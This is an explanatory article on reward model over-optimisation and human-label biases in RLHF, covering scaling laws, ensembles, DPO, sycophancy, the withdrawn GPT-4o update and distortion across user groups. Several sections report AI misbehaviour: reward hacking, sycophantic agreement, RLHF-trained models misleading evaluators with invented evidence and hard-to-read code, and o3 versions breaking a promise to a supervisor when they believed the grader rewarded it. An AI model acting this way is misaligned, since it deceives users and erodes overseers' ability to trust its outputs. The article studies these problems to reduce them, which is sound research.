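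| Answers sampled | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | −0.26 |

Quality peaks at about 21 samples. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is a dud, which the reward model then picks. Weakening the KL penalty by lowering β has the same effect in reinforcement learning. By the reweighting formula, duds make up 1.5 per cent of the best policy's answers when β is 1, 15 per cent when it is 0.5 and 99 per cent when it is 0.2.

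A real reward model also underrates some rare answers, but this doesn't offset the damage from overrating others, because training moves the policy toward the overrated answers and away from the underrated ones.

Comparisons that include duds would correct the mistake, but only about one random pair in 500 contains a dud. A set of 500 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, while a set of 10,000 would contain about 20. Real answers can go wrong in many ways, some much rarer than these duds, and a small dataset misses more of them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also attributes overrated answers to the limited size of the dataset. The errors tend to be largest on the kinds of answers that labellers never compared, and strong optimisation can move the policy towards those answers.

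Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that a set of human comparisons doesn't fully determine the reward model trained on it. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to the training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because the policy's answers became less like those in the training comparisons.

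### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and having people judge them all would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

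One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model clearly had flaws too.

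Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two simple formulas. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a score of 0 is the starting model's average:

gold score after reinforcement learning = d × (a − b log d)

gold score of best-of-n = d × (a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it.

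To see the shape of the first curve, take a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.39 |

The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. In this example, log d is 1.5 at the peak, so d = 4.48 and the divergence is 20. The score there is b × d, or 0.90. The gain falls to zero when log d = a/b, at a divergence of 148. With this formula, that divergence is always e², or 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, so a trainer who overshoots the peak slightly loses little of the gain.

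For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.12, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, and the gold score there is 0.75. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, so few users of best-of-n would reach such a peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. As divergence from the starting model grew, reinforcement learning both improved and damaged the policy more slowly than best-of-n did, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

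Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for a higher score still raises the true quality, by half as much as the score.

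### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed as the reward model grew, while b fell steadily. A small fall in b moves the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.55.

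More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the trends in a and b were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The researchers checked whether the small datasets had simply given the networks too few training steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655. The networks therefore needed more comparisons, not just more steps.

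The figure of 2,000 is not a general minimum. These labels had no errors, whereas InstructGPT's human labels supply 0.36 bit each, so about 5,600 of them would be needed to provide as much information. But Christiano's backflipping robot and Xie's judge of science answers each needed fewer than 1,000 labels. A narrow goal or a starting model with better features probably lowers the threshold. Gao and colleagues were surprised that the threshold wasn't much lower for larger reward models, and mention that other experiments at OpenAI had contradicted this result.

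The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would, but didn't raise the peak. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

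DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it also over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL penalty and had GPT-4 judge the results. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell.

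With weak penalties, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, and training on the rest made them worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and IPO over-optimised least. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula.

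The cause can't be quite the same as in reinforcement learning, because DPO never scores a new answer during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which doesn't constrain the policy enough. When both answers in a pair become less likely, nothing in the data determines which unseen answers gain the lost probability. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem, so the models weren't just learning to write longer summaries.

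### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, trainers can score each answer with several of them and distrust any answer whose scores differ. Suppose each of five reward models has an independent 10 per cent chance of overrating a particular bad answer. If the trainers use the lowest of the five scores, the answer gets too high a reward only when all five models overrate it, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening.

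Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of reward models using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, both methods prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, the most they tested. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the ensemble still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement.

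Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. In their best-of-n test on summaries, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the untuned policy.

| Reward models used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

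Most developers can't afford five pretraining runs, and even these reward models shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning against them, about half of a chat model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models kept rewarding a feature far beyond the range labellers had judged, so they didn't disagree and the ensemble applied no penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble averages out independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

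### Limiting the reward or renewing it

Trainers can also stop before the gold score peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that first trains several trial policies without a KL penalty and records the reward at which each one's gold score peaks. It then uses the most cautious of these values as the reward limit for the real run. This requires some measure of true quality, at least for the trial runs.

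Another option is to limit how high the reward can go. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces an answer's score with the Bradley-Terry probability that it would beat a reference answer. With a plain answer as the reference, the good answers in the toy example get 0.73 and the duds get 0.95. The duds still score highest, but their lead over good answers is now about the same as the lead of good answers over plain ones, instead of twice as large.

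A ceiling on the reward matters most when the reward model makes a few enormous errors, because a KL penalty then protects only weakly against them. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a million, raising it to 1 per cent adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000, the average score rises by 10.

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final score would rise by b × d × log k if k rounds of training each covered an equal part of the distance d. In the worked example at d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 0.39 to 3.17. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the first and that the distances covered in the rounds add up.

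*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a simulated labeller. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. But most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

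The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the prediction assumes, gave the worst results. Once such a policy had over-optimised, better reward models usually couldn't repair it, and its average gold score in the last two rounds never rose above zero. Each round trained the policy well past its peak, so shorter rounds might have given results closer to the prediction.

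### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

In all these experiments, a policy can exploit the reward model without any representation of it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, to find out whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this tendency reward-seeking. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers.

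They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards one style of code while users or developers prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the two copies then write different code, each in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in the run tended to follow the grader more. The relative weight they gave to users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed comparatively little.

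In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The documents had described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
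| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have scored higher on a test of honesty alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example in which a user asks a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

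To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase.

The o3 results come from a single run aimed at capabilities, so they don't show that reward models trained on human comparisons have the same effect. If such reward models do, collecting new comparisons would do little to correct it. A model that follows its grader can give excellent answers as long as the reward model is accurate, and labellers who compare those answers would find nothing wrong.

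### How far a given set of comparisons can take a policy

Trainers who have a fixed number of comparisons need to know how far to move the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

largest improvement = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

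The second term in the minimum comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data provide no information about any other answer. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ × √(2 log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't improve its answers but can still make them worse.

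With p at 1 per cent, 30,000 comparisons support a divergence of 6.4 and an improvement of up to 3.6σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises these figures to only 8.7 and 4.2σ. Useful optimisation therefore grows very slowly with the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. Those peaks rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. Reweighting the samples by the formula for the best policy gave similar results. They didn't train any policies, and reinforcement learning uses up divergence much faster than best-of-n, so 6.4 can't be used as the limit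 for a PPO run.

The proof also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models, including those in the experiment, do generalise to new answers, so the experiment's logarithmic pattern is better evidence than the proof. But in both, the labels come from the true scores, with at most random errors. A careful choice of divergence can't protect a policy from labellers who consistently prefer the worse answer.

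## Errors, biases and disagreements in human judgement

Labels can distort a reward model in three ways. Labellers may misread an answer or guess, which causes random error, the only one of the three problems that collecting more labels fixes. They may also share a bias, such as choosing whichever answer looks more polished. Or they may judge carefully and still disagree, because they want different things.

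Suppose several labellers independently judge the same pair of answers and the trainers keep the majority's choice. If the labellers make only random errors, each picks the better answer 84 per cent of the time, the earlier estimate for InstructGPT. If they share a bias towards polished answers and the worse answer is more polished, each picks the better one only 40 per cent of the time.

| Labellers per pair | Majority is right, random error only | Majority is right, shared bias |
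|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 40% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

When labellers share a bias, adding more of them makes the majority more reliably wrong. A reward model averages judgements in much the same way, even when each pair has only one label, because it fits one rule to many similar pairs.

Labels can look the same whether people share a bias towards polished answers or 60 per cent of them like polish and the rest don't. To tell a bias from a disagreement, trainers need another standard, such as a fact that someone can check.

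### Length

Part of the gains in OpenAI's 2020 experiment came from labellers' preference for long summaries. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons to find out how much of RLHF's improvement comes from length. Labellers judged only the first set, WebGPT, which contains answers to general questions. The labels for the second came from votes on Stack Exchange. For the third, RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both good and bad answers.

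| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

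The researchers calculated the share not due to length by comparing the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The formula did about as well as the reward model.

The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time, although these answers averaged 141 tokens and those of the policy trained for length only 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add description instead. A preference for length is therefore not purely a bias, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wants.

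The WebGPT labellers favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. During training, its predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when that was wrong. Length is easy to learn, so a small imbalance in the data was enough to make it dominate the scores.

Removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often gave mixed results. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained on the balanced data averaged 148 tokens and beat the normally trained one 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

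### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

To see whether human comparisons encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the labellers' choices on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer labellers chose. Truthfulness also made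 an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a correction with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and they too chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the questions and had no belief to defend, but they couldn't look anything up. The test was deliberately hard, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

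Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore took three sets of human comparisons and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

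| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement thus comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. A reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. Community Alignment, which drew its labellers from five countries, showed the weakest preference for agreement, which suggests that a broader group might help. But its labellers also saw different answers and had a different task, so the weaker preference may have another cause.

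Labellers can also have biases that don't depend on whether the answer agrees with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one that comes from changes in the labeller's state.

### How training amplifies a bias

Reinforcement learning can make a policy far more biased than its labellers. Suppose that, 62 per cent of the time, labellers choose an answer that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The endorsement then scores 0.5 points higher, and the reweighting formula gives the best policy's share of endorsements.

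| Endorsements from the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 11% | 60% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that gentle optimisation increases endorsement when endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Endorsements can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose labellers choose the endorsement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but 99 per cent reject it in the tenth because it is absurd. Endorsements then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 points lower than that of corrections, because the Bradley-Terry model converts the 99 per cent rejection into a gap of 4.6 points. Under strong optimisation the average matters less, and a few endorsements with very high scores can determine the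 result.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

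Reinforcement learning from human comparisons has mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues report that during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards texts that users said they liked, and the model repeated more of users' mistakes. Yet using the same reward model to pick the best of several responses reduced some forms of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human comparisons weren't the only cause.

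Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops the increase, which is a fixed penalty for agreeing with a false belief. The penalty would be 0.5 points in the example above. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The penalty requires software that can detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes too.

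They also see their results as support for replacing human judges with explicit rules or other models. Doing so doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised 20 such values and with rubrics that emphasised their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time and the second 36.9 per cent. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

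### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

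OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a shortage of human judgements is unlikely to explain the model's sycophancy. Users were rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial partly relied on the same kind of approval as the training, so it also failed to detect the sycophancy.

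By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

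### Wrong answers that persuade people

In the over-optimisation experiments, a policy exploited mistakes that a person might have noticed. A policy that exploits people's own mistakes is harder to correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs and got a reward if they passed two simple tests. This imitated the researchers' evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

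The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each argument and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgements. PPO barely changed how often the models were correct but considerably changed the evaluators' judgements.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
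|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, so they weren't trying less hard. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full tests but all of the evaluator's. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

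The reward in the programming experiment came from fixed tests, so its result shows the danger of optimising against weak checks, but not of learning from comparisons. The two question-answering results do involve rewards learned from human judgements. All the models were small, and the evaluators might have done better with more time.

### Helping the judges

When labellers share a bias, one reliable judge is more useful than many ordinary ones. In the opening example, an expert who was right 84 per cent of the time would beat the majority vote of 25 biased labellers, which was right 15 per cent of the time.

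Sharma and colleagues measured how much an ideal judge could reduce sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and let a judge choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the answers chosen by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge, which always preferred the truth but could only choose among the answers the model had written, the figure was about 25 per cent. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored, sycophancy fell further than with the ordinary reward model, but much less than with the ideal judge.

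Better judgements also help during training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But real judges have to find out what is correct, and in the same experiments tests and extra time weren't enough. The programming evaluators could run the code and write tests, but they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the resulting policy still became more misleading.

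Discussion can help. In the earlier summary project, researchers could usually settle their disagreements by talking. But discussion takes far more time per label, and people can agree on a wrong answer.

Researchers have also had language models split a task into parts, write tests, criticise an answer or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most of this work hadn't been tested on subtle, misleading errors, which judges most need help with. Such tests matter because an automatic detector that had found flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model.

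### Groups that want opposite things

No expert can settle a disagreement about taste, and strong optimisation can make a model follow the majority's taste almost all the time. Suppose 70 per cent of users always prefer short answers and 30 per cent always prefer long ones. The reward model scores short answers 0.85 points higher for everybody. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the best policy with β at 1 writes short answers 70 per cent of the time, matching the majority's share. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation and raises the figure to 84 per cent at 0.5 and 99.98 per cent at 0.1.

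If both groups care equally, always writing short answers does give the highest average satisfaction, although the minority never gets what it wants. The average suffers when the minority cares more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the trained policy achieves. They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses A over B with probability

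sigmoid(s × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B))

where a larger s means more consistent choices.

Take s = 10, and suppose 30 per cent of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while 70 per cent get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The minority nearly always chooses A, but the majority chooses B only 73 per cent of the time because its preference is weak. B still wins 51 per cent of all comparisons, so RLHF with strong optimisation produces a model that gives B. Average satisfaction is then 0.07, whereas A would have given 0.30, so the distortion is about 4.3.

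Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. For s = 10 this is about 5, even with infinitely many people. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 25.

A KL limit can make the worst-case distortion grow exponentially with s. This can happen when labellers mostly compare A and B with a popular answer C that the policy can hardly ever give. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each did against C. B may score higher than A because a tiny minority loves it, and the policy then chooses B even though most people would get something from A and nothing from B.

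Nash learning from human feedback instead aims to train a policy that no other allowed policy can beat more than half the time. This keeps the distortion within the bound of about 5 even with a KL limit, but it would also choose B in the example with two answers, because it uses the same 51 per cent figure. These bounds describe worst cases and don't measure how much satisfaction people lose with real assistants. Asking people how much they would pay for the better answer, as Whitfill and Slocum did, could supply the missing information about how strongly they care.

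Another approach, used in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), is to learn a separate reward function for each type of user. The paper shows that a family of models that can describe each individual's choices may not be able to describe the whole population's. To train a single policy for everyone, the method uses a weighted average of the groups' rewards. Somebody still has to choose the weights, even if more diverse labellers make the comparisons represent more of the people who will use the model.

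Developers can also let the assistant adapt to each user. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said one default personality couldn't suit everyone and promised users a choice of several. But adapting to a user can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented, and the profiles were part of the prompt rather than the training, so training with a personalised reward might have a different effect.

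Training a separate reward model for each group also requires more data. If trainers divided InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts equally among ten groups, each model would have only 3,300 to learn from, unless the trainers used data from all the groups to model the preferences they share.

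## What additional comparisons buy

The harm from dividing the comparisons among ten groups depends on how quickly a reward model improves with more data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured this with seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, a reward model trained on a tenth of the data would be about 3.7 points less accurate.

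### The same gain for twice the labels

Because each doubling of the comparisons raises accuracy by the same amount, each additional label helps less. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 takes 8,000 new labels, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes 32,000 for the same 1.1 points. If the trend continued, another 5 points would require a total of about 1.5 million comparisons. Labelling the new ones at two minutes each would take nearly 50,000 hours. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by 1.8 points, as much as tripling the comparisons. The trend must eventually end because labellers disagree with each other, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

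*Llama 2* reports using far more data, 2.92 million comparisons, to train reward models. Meta collected 1.42 million of these itself, and another 1.04 million came from Stack Exchange. Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the data it collected each week, and their accuracy had not levelled off by the end.

This fits the earlier measurement better than it seems to. Going from 64,000 comparisons to 1.42 million takes only four and a half doublings, so if each doubling adds the same gain, accuracy would still be rising. Meta's later batches also compared answers from newer policies, which may have sustained the gains.

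Even after all this labelling, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched labellers' choices on only 63.2 per cent of new helpfulness pairs. It matched 80.7 per cent of their choices when they rated one response significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. More comparisons can't do much to raise accuracy on pairs where people barely have a preference. Meta argues that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the policy.

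### Why 10,000 examples can look like enough

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public preference datasets. The models kept improving on new pairs from the same dataset as the training data grew. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 per cent per doubling of the data, depending on the model, and larger models generally gained less.

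On RewardBench, whose questions often differ from the training data, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, were often as good as the whole. The choice of dataset mattered more. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The finding that 10,000 examples are enough applies to this one benchmark, whose scores poorly predict the results of reinforcement learning.

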